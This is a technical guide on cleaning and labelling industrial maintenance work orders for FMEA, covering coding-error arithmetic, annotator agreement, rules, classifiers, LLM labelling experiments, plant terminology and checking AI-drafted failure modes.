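Suppose 40 of a plant's 200 work orders are actually for seal leaks. Staff code 25% of those 40 as something else, and 5% of the other 160 as seal leaks.

| | Coded as seal leak | Coded as something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a seal leak | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Really another job | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

Of the 38 orders recorded as seal leaks, 8 (21%) are other jobs, and 10 real leaks are missing. These errors nearly cancel out, so the total is only two below the true count of 40. An engineer who reads the 38 orders to find out why seals leak will find some causes that have nothing to do with seals.

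The total is nearly right only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. With the same error rates but 10 real leaks, the record would have 7.5 + 9.5 = 17 on average, far too many. With 100 real leaks it would have 75 + 5 = 80, which is too few. If the plant knows its error rates, it can correct the total without correcting a single order. For L real leaks among 200 orders,

recorded leaks = 0.75 × L + 0.05 × (200 − L), so L = (recorded leaks − 10) / 0.70

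With 38 recorded leaks, the estimated actual number is L = 28 / 0.70 = 40. This estimate is good enough for an occurrence rating, but it doesn't identify the ten missing leaks.

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the code from the technician's note. If the errors in the codes are random, most notes about leaking seals still have the right code, and the model can learn the right pattern, though it will need more examples. If the errors come from a habit, such as a night shift coding every leaking seal as "pump, general", the model can learn that habit too.

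Testing against the same codes can also favor a worse model. A perfect model would find all 40 leaks but agree with only 30 + 152 = 182 of the 200 codes. Its measured accuracy would be 91% and its F1 score 0.77, because the test would count ten correct answers as false alarms and eight more as missed leaks. A model that had learned to copy every coding error would score 100%, so the developer would choose it even though it is wrong about 18 of the 200 orders.

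### Auditing a sample

To measure the error rates of the codes in its maintenance records, a plant needs more accurate labels to compare them with. The team should first write down what counts as a failure, at which level of the equipment, and how to treat several work orders for one event. Two engineers then label the same random sample of work orders without seeing the existing codes or each other's labels.

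The sample has to include orders from both columns of the table. Suppose an archive of 20,000 orders has the same proportions as the example. A check of 100 orders coded as seal leaks would find about 21 errors, and a check of 100 other orders would find about 6 missed leaks. The second group contains 16,200 orders, so it includes 1,000 missed leaks that a team would never find by auditing only the orders coded as seal leaks.

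The two engineers will disagree on some orders, and the usual measure of how far they agree is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of orders on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose they label 100 orders:

| | Engineer B: seal leak | Engineer B: other |
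|---|---|---|
| Engineer A: seal leak | 18 | 6 |
| Engineer A: other | 4 | 72 |

Engineers A and B agree on 90 of the 100 orders, so p_o = 0.90. A labels 24% of the orders as leaks and B labels 22%, so p_e = 0.24 × 0.22 + 0.76 × 0.78 = 0.646. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.72.

Kappa is more informative than plain agreement when failures are rare. If two engineers each found six leaks in 100 orders, with only one in common, they would agree on 90 orders, but kappa would be just 0.11.

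This agreement limits what any later test can show. On each of the ten disputed orders one engineer must be wrong, so their average accuracy can't be above 95%. Scored against A's labels, engineer B would have an F1 of 0.78. A model that scores 0.80 against the same labels is about as good as a second engineer, and one that scores 0.95 has probably learned A's labeling habits. The engineers can improve the labels by discussing the disputed orders and agreeing on an answer for each. The team can then compare the resulting labels with the original codes to get the error rates.

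Two engineers can also agree on a label and both be wrong. If they read "seal burned up" in eight records, they would probably give all eight the same label. The team should check some of the sample against other evidence, such as parts invoices, downtime logs, or the account of the technician who did the job.

*Agreement Behavior of Isolated Annotators for Maintenance Work-Order Data Mining* (Hastings, Sexton and colleagues, 2019) measured how well six experts agreed when labelling words from real excavator records. Each expert spent about 30 minutes choosing standard terms for the words and sorting them into items, problems, solutions and unknowns. On a version of kappa for more than two people, their agreement was 0.85 for the terms but only 0.66 for the sorting. By one convention in the field, only values above about 0.7 are good. The experts labelled single words, some of them shorthand,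 so a plant can't assume the same figures for whole work orders and would need to measure its own.

### Cleaning with rules and small models

An engineer can correct many records with rules that compare one field with another. *Cleaning historical maintenance work order data for reliability analysis* (Hodkiewicz and Ho, 2016) applies such rules to records of heavy mobile equipment from several organisations, where location, failure mode, maintenance action and order status were often missing or wrong. The corrections drew on the free text, knowledge of how each operation did its maintenance, and the machine's stage of life. For example, a rule might reclassify a preventive order as a failure if the text mentions a leak and the machine had stopped unexpectedly. *Extracting failure time data from industrial maintenance records using text mining* (Arif-Uz-Zaman, Cholette and colleagues, 2017)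 similarly combines work orders with downtime data. The great advantage of rules is that another engineer can read them, disagree, and run them again. However, rules require someone who knows the site, and a rule for one plant's booking habits may be wrong at the next.

A classifier learns such distinctions from labelled examples. Lukens and colleagues used one that domain experts had trained to recognise failures in repair descriptions. It classed "replace failed seal" as a failure and "install seal pot" as an ordinary job, though staff had marked neither as a failure. Using its labels, the estimated mean time between failures fell from thousands of years to 15 months. This estimate is plausible, since the pumps needed a repair every 12 months and an emergency repair every 37 months, but that is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate. Checking a random sample of its answers would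 be a better test.

Labelling the examples is most of the work. Active learning reduces it by selecting which records a person labels. A model is trained on a few labelled records, a person labels one that it classifies with low confidence, and the model is trained again. Kulkarni, Terpenny and Prabhu (2023), in *Leveraging Active Learning for Failure Mode Acquisition*, tried this on ten years of records from eight Australian mining excavators. With 185 of 2,303 records (8%) labelled, their model identified failure modes with an F1 score of 0.89 according to the abstract and 0.88 according to the detailed results. Identifying all the failure modes by hand had taken 52 hours, so labelling 185 records at the same pace would take about four.

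The saving in labels is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. An ordinary random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, scored 0.86. Two other ways of choosing uncertain records scored 0.85 and 0.83, so active learning beat the random forest only with the right selection rule. A plant can't know in advance which rule will work best on its records. Active learning also selects the most ambiguous records for labeling, and engineers are most likely to disagree on those, so a second person should label at least some of them.

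Kulkarni and colleagues also used the maintenance-type field to exclude planned work and accidental damage. The model therefore never received breakdowns that staff had coded as planned. The F1 score can't reflect this omission because the test data excluded those records too.

Topic modelling needs no labels. It groups words that tend to occur together, and people then decide what each group means. It worked badly on the excavator records. One method found 99 topics, and two others found 22 and 25, close to the real number of failure modes, but many of the topics were hard to interpret. Clustering the records by sentence similarity was no better. The clusters matched the true failure modes with a score of about 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

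It worked much better on the blowout preventers that Younus and colleagues describe. *Understanding the main failure scenarios of subsea blowout preventers systems* (de Aguiar, Narcizo and colleagues, 2023) selected 1,312 reports on four components from an international database of 6,380. It used latent semantic analysis, which gives rare words more weight than common ones and then compresses the table of words and reports into a few groups, in this case 16. Four experts independently interpreted each group from its main words and most typical reports. They agreed on most groups and settled the rest by discussion.

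The difference is probably due to the records. The blowout-preventer reports averaged 448 words, while the excavator notes were under 50 characters. The database also has a written rule on what to report, which excludes preventive replacements. A plant with one-line notes will probably get results closer to those for the excavators.

The experts confirmed that the groups made sense, not that each report was in the right group. The method is also biased towards common failures. The database has one category for two kinds of shear ram, the blades that cut the pipe and seal the well, although an FMEA team would need rows for both. All the shear-ram groups described the same kind, almost certainly because reports on the other were much rarer.

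### Large language models as record cleaners

LLMs can read short notes without training on the plant's own labels, and researchers have recently begun using them to clean and label maintenance records. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025) applies LLM agents to logs intended for a predictive model. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2025) compares models on a fixed set of labels. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) derives candidate lists of failure modes and actions from records grouped by system and hardware.

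*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) addresses codes missing from the menu. An LLM drafts a three-level set of codes from ISO 14224, a standard for reliability and maintenance data, then assigns them to work orders based on the descriptions. When it codes orders with low confidence, it proposes new codes. This is a sensible use of doubtful cases, but it misses errors in orders coded with high confidence. New codes can also overlap with old ones and split one failure mode between two rows of the FMEA, so an engineer should approve each addition.

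How a plant uses the LLM's answers may matter as much as the choice of model. In the example of 200 orders, 18 codes were wrong. Suppose an LLM is right about 95% of orders, whether or not the existing code is right. If it overwrites every code, it corrects about 17 of the 18 errors but introduces 9 new ones, leaving 10. At 90% accuracy it would leave 20, more than before. If the 95% model only flags the orders where it disagrees with the code, an engineer has about 26 to check instead of 200. If the engineer decides those correctly, about one error remains. The real result will be somewhat worse, because a vague note can mislead both the engineer and the model. *Mixed Initiative Approach for Reliable Tagging of Maintenance* uses a similar division of labour, estimating how reliable each automatic label is so that experts can concentrate on the doubtful ones.

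Filling in empty cause fields requires more caution. Given the entry "seal failed, replaced", an LLM may well suggest wear as the cause, because seals often fail from wear. If the plant stores such answers as findings, its archive will accumulate cases of wear that nobody observed. The model should be allowed to answer "unknown", and the plant should store any causes it infers in a separate column from those that technicians observed.

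The missing causes are better collected while the pump is open. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) argues that extracting information from old notes gives only shallow knowledge, with little connection to how the system works, and that people need to document those connections explicitly. Asking for more detail can backfire if it only makes the menus longer, so Sexton and colleagues recommend requiring coded entries only in as much detail as the analysis needs, and setting aside time for data entry. Follow-up also helps. In the example from Lukens and colleagues, the company began tracking orders with no recorded cost, and the share with a cost rose from about 20% to over 90% within three years. The recording of causes would probably take longer to improve, because someone has to examine the failed part, whereas a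 cost can come from an invoice.

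## Getting a model to understand plant and product terminology

A model can misunderstand the wording of a maintenance note even when the note is complete and accurate. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, gives an example from a rice-processing plant: "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", which means that someone changed a bearing on the dryer elevator in the parboiling area. A technician there can read it at a glance, but a model has to work out the machine, the part and the action from a few fragments. If it gets the part wrong, the FMEA team will undercount bearing failures by one.

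### Four ways to misread a note

Abbreviations and misspellings are the most visible difficulty. The rice plant's records also contain "Plmbr Blck" for plummer block, the housing that holds a bearing. Technicians have little choice but to shorten words, because the short-text field in the plant's SAP software holds only 40 characters. Payette, Abdul-Nour and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Failure Modes and Effect Analysis for Technical Language Processing*, found the same habits at the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, where one note is a request for a new container of "gel de sili" (silica gel) and another contains a misspelling of the French word for "fan".

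Ordinary words with a local meaning are harder to notice because nothing looks wrong. An elevator in a rice mill lifts grain. "Stone" in the mill's short texts usually names a component, so a model that takes it for a foreign object will report a cause that nobody observed. Similarly, "Hodi belt conv" is the name of a conveyor, but a program looking for parts could easily report a failed conveyor belt.

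Some terms are close in meaning but name different failures. A fouled compressor has dirt on its blades and gradually loses efficiency until someone washes it. A compressor stalls when air stops flowing smoothly over its blades, which can happen suddenly and damage the machine. Fouling can contribute to a stall, and both reduce output, so the two terms appear in similar sentences. An FMEA still needs separate rows for them, probably with different severity and detection ratings.

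The fourth difficulty is that notes mix languages. A remark in the rice plant's style reads "grease nahi tha, brg jam", which is Hindi and English for "there was no grease, bearing jammed". A program that recognises only the English words misses "nahi" ("not"), which makes this a lubrication failure. At Hydro-Québec, a French note about a cooling system refers to the "1er stage". "Stage" is apparently English here, since in French it normally means a training placement.

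### How a model turns a note into an answer

Older language-processing software first cleans the text, often by deleting stop words, common words such as "the" and "to" that supposedly add little. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that no universal list of stop words exists, particularly for technical text. Lukens, Sharp and Sexton (2023) give the example of the note "Pump not workin g" in *Technical Language Processing (TLP)*, a tutorial for maintenance analysts. Standard tools may delete "not", which reverses the meaning. Stemming, which cuts words down to a root, can also produce roots that aren't words. LLMs normally skip this cleaning, but a plant's own software may do it before the text reaches them.

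The next step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A modern model has a fixed list of tokens, chosen because they are common in its mostly general training text. "Bearing" will usually be a single token, but "brg" may be split into "br" and "g", which also occur in thousands of unrelated words, so the model has to infer the meaning from their combination and the surrounding text.

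The software then converts the tokens into numbers. The simplest method, bag of words, counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Analysts compare two notes by the cosine of the angle between their lists of counts, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The notes "seal leaking" and "leak in seal" mean the same thing but share only the word "seal", so the cosine similarity of their word counts is 1 / (√2 × √3), or 0.41. "Seal leaking" and "seal replaced" mean different things but have a higher similarity of 1 / (√2 × √2), or 0.50. The abbreviation "vlv" and the full word "valve" have a similarity of zero.

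Word embeddings improve on this by giving each word a list of numbers learned from the words around it, so that words used in similar ways end up close together. Their quality depends on the text they are trained on. The tutorial by Lukens and colleagues compares embeddings trained on 5,485 public excavator work orders, which average 4.8 words each, with embeddings trained on Google News. The work-order embeddings placed "leak" closest to "replace", "changeout" and "repair", which tend to appear near it but don't mean the same thing. The Google News embeddings placed it next to "leaking" and "leakage", which are much better matches, but they also matched "bucket" with "basket" and "instrument" with "woodwind instrument". When the search covered only words from the work orders, the Google News embeddings' best match for "instrument" was "trumpet", which was included because one work order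 reports that the trumpet of an air horn has fallen off.

LLMs also use a step called attention, which adjusts the numbers for each token according to the other tokens in the text. "Seal" therefore gets a different representation next to "pump" than next to "harbour". Attention resolves many ambiguities in a full paragraph but fewer in a five-word note. It does not help with another of the tutorial's examples, a work request "per proc 343", unless the model also has procedure 343.

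A model produces the most probable label or wording. The note "Brg chng" (bearing change) records an action but no failure mode. A model that must supply one will probably answer "bearing wear", which is reasonable but could be wrong if someone changed the bearing as a precaution. The answer doesn't show whether the failure mode came from the note or was a guess.

An engineer can separate reading errors from judgment errors by asking the model to write out each note in full before labelling it. A technician can then check 50 of these expansions to see whether the vocabulary is the problem.

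### Technical language processing

In *Technical Language Processing*, Brundage, Sexton and colleagues (2020) named the work of adapting language tools to engineering text. They argued that researchers designed the standard tools for non-technical language, and that companies using them on engineering text get results that nobody has properly verified and that staff don't trust. They called on the maintenance community to produce three shared resources: ways of representing data that suit a stated goal, flexible dictionaries and definitions of the kinds of terms to extract, and more public datasets, both raw and labelled.

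Dima, Lukens and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting natural language processing for technical text*, explain that mainstream natural language processing transfers badly to technical text because it depends on very large collections of standard text and a lot of computing power, and because its training and tests favour shallow heuristics. They propose treating language processing as a system of people and tools instead of a chain of algorithms. *Keyphrase Extraction for Technical Language Processing* adds that many technical fields have too little labelled data and no widely agreed vocabulary. It cites two projects on military aircraft logs in which developers wrote special rules for misspellings, erratic punctuation and multi-word terms.

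An analyst working this way starts from the intended use, borrows standard tools only where they fit, and works with a domain expert throughout. Software does as much of the expert's routine work as possible, and the vocabulary comes from manuals, ontologies and other existing documents. The intended use affects how the analyst should treat a note. Someone has to decide whether "brg chng" was a failure if the note will be used for an occurrence rating, but the analyst should set it aside when filling in the cause column, where it is useless.

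LLMs have weakened the part of this argument about general technical vocabulary, since they were trained on far more engineering text than the tools of 2020 and can often expand "brg" unaided. The part about local knowledge has held up better. *Advancing Technical Language Processing and Large Language Models in Industrial Applications*, a report by Dawson, Lukens and Sharp on the field's meetings in 2024, still describes popular models as built for everyday text and hard to integrate into complex engineering systems.

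### GPT-3.5 before and after fine-tuning

In *Large Language Models for Failure Mode Classification*, Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li (2023) ran what they describe as the first test of LLMs on this task. They gave GPT-3.5 short observations from work orders, such as "leaking fluid" or "triping", and asked it to assign each observation a failure mode code from a list of 22 in ISO 14224, an oil and gas industry standard. An expert had labelled 502 observations for training, 62 for validation and 62 for testing. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it shows which errors came from the vocabulary.

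Given a simple instruction, the model produced full sentences that other software couldn't use. When the researchers asked for the failure mode alone, it used both "Leakage" and "Leaking" for the same failure, and it used at least five different phrases when it couldn't identify the failure mode. Including the list of valid codes in the prompt helped, but the model still produced some that weren't on the list. It returned "Fail to open" for "sticking shu", and it alternated between "Fail to function" and "Failure to function".

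The F1 score was 0.46 without fine-tuning and 0.81 with it. Flair, a much smaller text classifier trained on the same examples, scored 0.60. Without fine-tuning, adding examples to the prompt barely changed the score.

Most of the improvement came from one code, "Minor in-service problems", which covered 17 of the 62 test observations. The model's F1 score on it rose from 0.11 to 1.00. A score of 0.11 is what the model would get by labelling one of the 17 correctly, in which case it gained 16 right answers on this code, out of about 22 in total. The code is a catch-all, and nobody can tell from its name what a particular group of engineers puts in it. Fine-tuning taught the model how these engineers use it. The average F1 score across codes, which weights all codes equally, rose only from 0.53 to 0.62.

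Closely related codes were still a problem. The list contains "Breakdown", "Fail to function" and "Failure to start on demand", and an observation such as "does not work" could arguably belong to any of them. The fine-tuned model classified all seven breakdowns correctly but got all three cases of "Fail to function" wrong. Three cases are very few, and the model's overall accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 89% based on about 50 correct answers out of 62.

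The tutorial by Lukens and colleagues applies methods that need less computation to the same data. A linear bag-of-words classifier scored 0.54 after training on a laptop for one or two hundredths of a second. It beat the LLM that had not been fine-tuned, and it is a sensible baseline for any plant that already has labelled notes.

### Linking failures to sensors

Working out which sensor would detect a leak requires more engineering knowledge than choosing the right code for it, and it matters for the detection rating. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill with 2,667 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer, based on ISO tables that show which measurements can reveal which failures in ten kinds of asset. Some questions ask for the most relevant sensor for a failure, some for the failure that a sensor could reveal, and others for the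 option that doesn't belong.

The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 60.4%. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a sample of the questions, and guessing a single option each time would score about 28%. The experts agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.46), so some answers the test counts as wrong may be defensible. The questions also rely on the strong assumption that every blank cell in an ISO table means the sensor is irrelevant.

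To separate knowledge from familiarity with the wording, the researchers reordered and relabelled the options and had another LLM rephrase the questions. On these altered questions, o1 scored 49.8%, according to the *FailureSensorIQ leaderboard*. It answered both versions of a question correctly 44.2% of the time. Part of the drop came from choosing extra options, because the prompt didn't specify how many answers were right. Letting models search Wikipedia and research papers did not reliably help. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the better open models, fell from 55.8% to 48.4% with search.

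The models on the leaderboard, led by o1 and o3-mini, all date from 2025 or earlier. The most recent published result on this test is for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, fine-tuned it on 2,133 of the questions and tested it on the other 534. Its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 88.0%. However, they split the questions at random, so both groups contain questions built from the same templates and tables, and the model could do well by remembering the tables. On two altered versions of the test questions, it scored 43.1% and 40.8%.

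Those last two figures warrant some caution. Damarla and Zhu also tested a search method that uses no LLM and compares each option separately with the training questions. It scored 73.4% on the original questions and 29.2% on the simpler altered set. Changing the order or labels of the options shouldn't affect such a method, so the altered questions or their scoring probably differed in other ways.

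The closest evidence for 2026 models is a companion test from the same IBM group, *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It has 6,690 questions, written from 118 expert rules for 16 types of equipment, mostly in buildings. Each question describes abnormal readings and asks which inspection or repair should follow, so the test covers maintenance actions rather than sensor choice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6%, GPT-5.4 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.7%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0%.

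These models are clearly ahead of the typical practitioner on such questions, but they are sensitive to wording. Rewriting the symbolic conditions as prose lowered scores by an average of 4.2 percentage points across 17 models. In another version, De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons, for example from "above 80°F" to "below 80°F". The original action no longer followed, so the right answer was "None of the above", but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63% of the time. This resembles the problem with near-synonyms in an FMEA, where "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" share most of their words but are different failure modes.

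Each question includes a short description of the equipment, which De Silva and colleagues wrote with industry experts. Removing the description reduced the accuracy of three models by 8.6% to 10.2%. This suggests that a plant could help an LLM understand its work orders by giving it similar descriptions of the main machines, which staff could write in a day or two.

### Hand-written rules against an LLM

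Raj compared hand-written rules with an LLM on notes like those from the rice plant. The plant's records were confidential, so Raj wrote a program that generates similar ones. It simulated 18 machines for a year and produced 400 work orders: 357 failures, 34 lubrication rounds and 9 modifications. The texts contain abbreviations, words cut off at the 40-character limit and remarks in mixed Hindi and English. The program left most cause fields blank and deliberately gave some jobs the wrong work type. It stored the true answers separately, so Raj could score every extraction.

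The rules first use a table to expand abbreviations, such as "brg" to "bearing". They remove the machine's name before looking for parts, which prevents the mistake with "Hodi belt conv". A part named in the text gets a confidence of 0.92 if the order also shows that the store issued one, and 0.75 otherwise. The rules accept a failure mode only if it makes sense for the part, so belt slippage requires a belt. When the text gives no failure mode, they fill in the usual one for that part, mark it as inferred, and give it a confidence of 0.55.

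The LLM was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with reasoning effort set to low. It had to choose from the same vocabulary as the rules or answer "other" and give a phrase. The table shows the share of correct answers for the LLM, the rules, and the combination that Raj eventually adopted.

| Field | LLM alone | Rules | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | 55.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
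| Root cause | 46.9% | 62.3% | not reported |
| Component | 87.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Symptom | 53.5% | 59.7% | 61.1% |
| Action | 92.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% |

The rules scored low on root causes mostly by design. They assigned a cause to only 62% of the failures, because many orders contained no evidence of one, and every cause they assigned was correct.

The LLM repeatedly took the work type "Preventive" literally. Staff at the rice plant had used this label for some replacements of worn bearings and belts, and the simulated records reproduced this usage. The LLM classified many of these failures as planned work. When Raj let it override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the results. If it made the same error on those 99 orders when working alone, this could explain as much as 28 of the 33.5 percentage points between its failure-mode score and that of the rules. Explaining the plant's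 use of the label in the prompt might then recover much of the difference, and would be easy to test.

The lost failures also affected diagnosis. Raj asked 28 questions about the most likely root cause of a repeated failure on a particular machine. The system answered 23 correctly (82.1%) using rules alone and 21 (75.0%) with the LLM overriding the rules. The most common entry in the plant's root-cause column was correct for 15. Because the drop is only two questions, the 99 missing failures are the stronger evidence that the LLM shouldn't override the rules on this label.

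Raj then used the LLM to check the rules' answers. The system raises its confidence in an answer if the LLM's answer matches. If the LLM's answer differs, the system keeps the rules' answer but lowers its confidence by 0.15. Technicians review the least certain answers first, so they see disputed ones sooner. The LLM may also fill in empty fields other than the component, with a confidence of at most 0.7, but it can't reclassify a failure as planned work if the rules found a part or a symptom. It filled in 8 missing actions and 5 missing symptoms correctly, and got 2 of each wrong.

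This policy prevents the worst damage, but it could create a lot of unnecessary checking. The rules were right and the LLM wrong on at least 33.5% of the 350 failures scored. If every disagreement went to the technicians, they would have to confirm at least 117 correct answers, while the rules made only about 39 errors in total. A more accurate LLM would make the second reading much more worthwhile.

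The experiment doesn't show what the strongest models can do. Raj used one LLM, one prompt and little reasoning, and the same model came last of 29 in the test by De Silva and colleagues, with 30.4%. The rules also had an unusual advantage, since Raj wrote the abbreviation table and the synonyms alongside the program that generated the notes. A real plant would have abbreviations that weren't in the table. Raj acknowledges both limits and proposes a test on 50 to 100 hand-labelled orders from a real plant. With 100 orders, a measured accuracy of 89% would have a 95% interval of about 81% to 94%. A test of that size could distinguish 89% from 55%, but not from the 93% that a strong LLM might score.

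### Comparing the remedies

An abbreviation table is the remedy that takes the least effort, and it makes most of the others work better. In the excavator notes, 238 words made up 80% of the text after simple cleaning, so an experienced technician could go through the most important ones in an afternoon. Payette and colleagues built one dictionary for misspellings and another for abbreviations and acronyms. Using them to normalise the Hydro-Québec texts cut the vocabulary from 31,721 to 20,726 words. The main risk is a short form with two meanings, which the table will expand wrongly whenever the other meaning was intended. Recording the site or type of equipment for each entry helps, as does leaving ambiguous ones unexpanded.

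A controlled vocabulary limits the answers to an agreed list, so that "Leakage" and "Leaking" become one failure mode. ISO 14224 provides such lists for equipment, failure modes and failure mechanisms. A plant that uses them doesn't have to invent its own and can compare itself with other companies more easily, but it still has to map them to local practice. Raj extended the standard for rice machinery and ended up with 26 components, 20 failure modes and 13 root causes. One of those failure modes is "bearing wear", but the standard lists wear as a failure mechanism. An FMEA team might well put wear in the cause column, so it should decide which level each term belongs to before counting anything.

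An ontology adds relations between the terms, such as which failure modes can affect which parts. Software can then reject a statement that a gearbox casing is slipping, or at least flag it for review. An ontology helps most with contradictions of this kind. It helps less with near-synonyms such as "fouled" and "stalled", because a compressor can be both and the ontology would allow either term. The main drawback is the time engineers spend defining the relations and keeping them up to date. Raj's ontology has fewer formal definitions than the published reference ontologies for maintenance, because its main purpose is to record where each extracted statement came from and whether anyone has verified it.

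Existing FMEAs can also supply the labels for training a model. Payette and colleagues used this approach for entity recognition, in which a model marks the words in a text that name a part, a failure mode or some other kind of item. They took terms from Hydro-Québec's FMEA of one type of substation equipment, including the names of 92 components, 23 failure modes and 17 degradation mechanisms. A program labelled exact matches for these terms in the normalised work orders, which avoided most of the manual labelling. They then trained a French language model on these labels, using more than 15,000 work orders from 2010 to 2017.

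The model's F1 score was 0.98 for failure modes but only 0.37 for degradation mechanisms, the physical processes that lead to a failure. These were rare in the notes, and the model found 29% of them. The cause column of an FMEA would therefore benefit least from the model. The 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks, because the test labels apparently came from the same matching program. If so, the program would score 1.00, and the test doesn't measure whether the model recognises wording that the dictionary lacks. Payette and colleagues note that the model struggles with unseen terms. A few hundred notes labelled by hand, including some in which the program found nothing, would give a fairer test.

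Labels taken from an FMEA also carry over its gaps, so they are poorly suited to finding failure modes that the team never listed. They still work well for counting how often known failure modes occur, which helps with occurrence ratings.

Fine-tuning can teach a model conventions that aren't in any dictionary, like the use of "Minor in-service problems". Each experiment cost Stewart and colleagues about one US dollar in computing, but labelling costs much more. Producing 502 labels would take about 11 hours at the pace of the experts who labelled the excavator records by hand. The results of Damarla and Zhu suggest that the model may also learn the phrasing of its training examples too closely.

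| Remedy | Main cost | Best evidence of its effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation table | A few hours to start, then regular updates | 35% smaller vocabulary (Payette and colleagues) | Short forms with two meanings |
| ISO 14224 codes | Mapping local terms to the standard | More consistent answers, though GPT-3.5 still invented codes (Stewart and colleagues) | Missing or overlapping codes |
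| Ontology | Engineers' time to define and maintain relations | Flagged all 7 failures outside the vocabulary, in synthetic data (Raj) | Little help with near-synonyms |
| FMEA-guided entity recognition | Dictionaries, an existing FMEA and model training | F1 of 0.98 for failure modes, 0.37 for degradation mechanisms (Payette and colleagues) | Test labels from the same dictionary |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds of expert labels | F1 from 0.46 to 0.81 on 62 observations (Stewart and colleagues) | Sensitivity to new wording |

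The figures come from different tasks and data, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Ranking them by cost is easier. A plant could start with a prompt that gives a current LLM an abbreviation table, short descriptions of the plant's machines and a list of codes with a sentence on how staff use each one. It could then test the result on 100 hand-labelled notes. Fine-tuning or building a full ontology makes sense if the remaining errors are frequent and follow a pattern. The same choice may not suit a second plant.

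### Noticing and approving new terms

A vocabulary goes out of date as a plant buys new equipment and technicians change how they write. Payette and colleagues found that some acronyms at Hydro-Québec had changed over the years, particularly when the company replaced its computer systems, and that some codes no longer appeared in any accessible document. An abbreviation table therefore needs to record when each meaning was in use.

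Raj's system collects possible new terms from coded fields whose entries match nothing in the vocabulary, failure modes that don't fit the part, and cases where the rules found nothing and the LLM answered "other". It groups similar phrases and shows them to an engineer with the work orders they came from. The vocabulary doesn't change until the engineer approves a phrase as a new term or makes it a synonym of an existing one. The engineer can also reject it. To test this, Raj had the simulated Hodi conveyor develop gearbox oil leaks from a blocked breather in the tenth month, a failure that the vocabulary didn't include. The system flagged all seven cases. Nobody has yet measured how well the process works with real engineers, who may have to reject hundreds of misspellings for every new failure mode.

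LLMs can also propose terms directly from the records. In *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (2025), an LLM derived 15 failure modes from 1,065 logs on power converters. The most common, at around 20% of the logs, was a malfunction of the "Q8 breaker". This term is more specific than a general code for electrical failures, and more useful to someone maintaining those turbines. But Q8 could easily be a different breaker in another design. Grouping the records by hardware first, as in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, reduces the risk of confusing the two.

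All of these methods, like the use of low-confidence orders in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, depend on unusual wording or signs of uncertainty. If a new seal material swells in hot oil but technicians still write "seal leak", the vocabulary check will find nothing new. Engineers have to examine the failed seals to discover the new cause.

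A plant that approves a new term should also apply it to its old notes. If it adds "breather blocked" in June and relabels nothing, its records will show no blocked breathers before June and several afterwards, and a model trained on them could treat this as a new and growing problem. The plant should also keep the previous version of the vocabulary so that it can undo a bad decision. Raj's system logs each change but can't yet reverse one.

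## Checking AI-drafted failure modes and risk ratings

A model that interprets a plant's vocabulary correctly can still draft an FMEA that omits half the failure modes. Missing rows are harder to notice than wrong ones, so it makes sense to check a draft for omissions before checking its rows and ratings for errors.

### How omissions multiply

An LLM usually drafts an FMEA in stages. It lists the components, then the failure modes of each component, then the causes and effects. A component that it misses in the first stage takes all its failure modes with it. Suppose a product has 20 components with five failure modes each, or 100 in total. If the model finds 60% of the components and 70% of the failure modes of each, it finds

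0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

or 42 of the 100. Of the 58 missing failure modes, 40 belong to the eight components that it never listed. If it also finds only 80% of the causes of each failure mode, the draft contains about 34% of the causal chains.

If an AI draft has 45 rows and only three are wrong, its precision is 93%, and a reviewer will find almost nothing to correct in those rows, even if the draft omits failure modes. Precision can also favour the wrong model, because a model that writes little makes few mistakes. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) scored generated explanations against a complete list of the facts they should contain. In all three languages tested, ranking the models by precision gave a different order from ranking them by F1, which also penalises omissions.

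An engineer's time does the most good in completing the component list. That would raise the total from 42 to 70, while finding every failure mode of the 12 listed components would raise it only to 60, and an engineer can compare 20 names with the parts list in a few minutes. Components also differ in importance. If the eight missing ones are brackets and covers with only 16 failure modes between them, the model finds 84% × 70%, or 59%, of the total. If one of them is the brake cylinder, its omission matters far more than the percentage.

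Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes an assistant for a related kind of hazard analysis. The assistant first produces a system description for engineers to check, before it lists hazards. In *Build DFMEA Using Generative AI Based on Products Requirements* (2026), the model derives a system hierarchy from a block diagram before it drafts the table, so engineers could review the hierarchy at that point.

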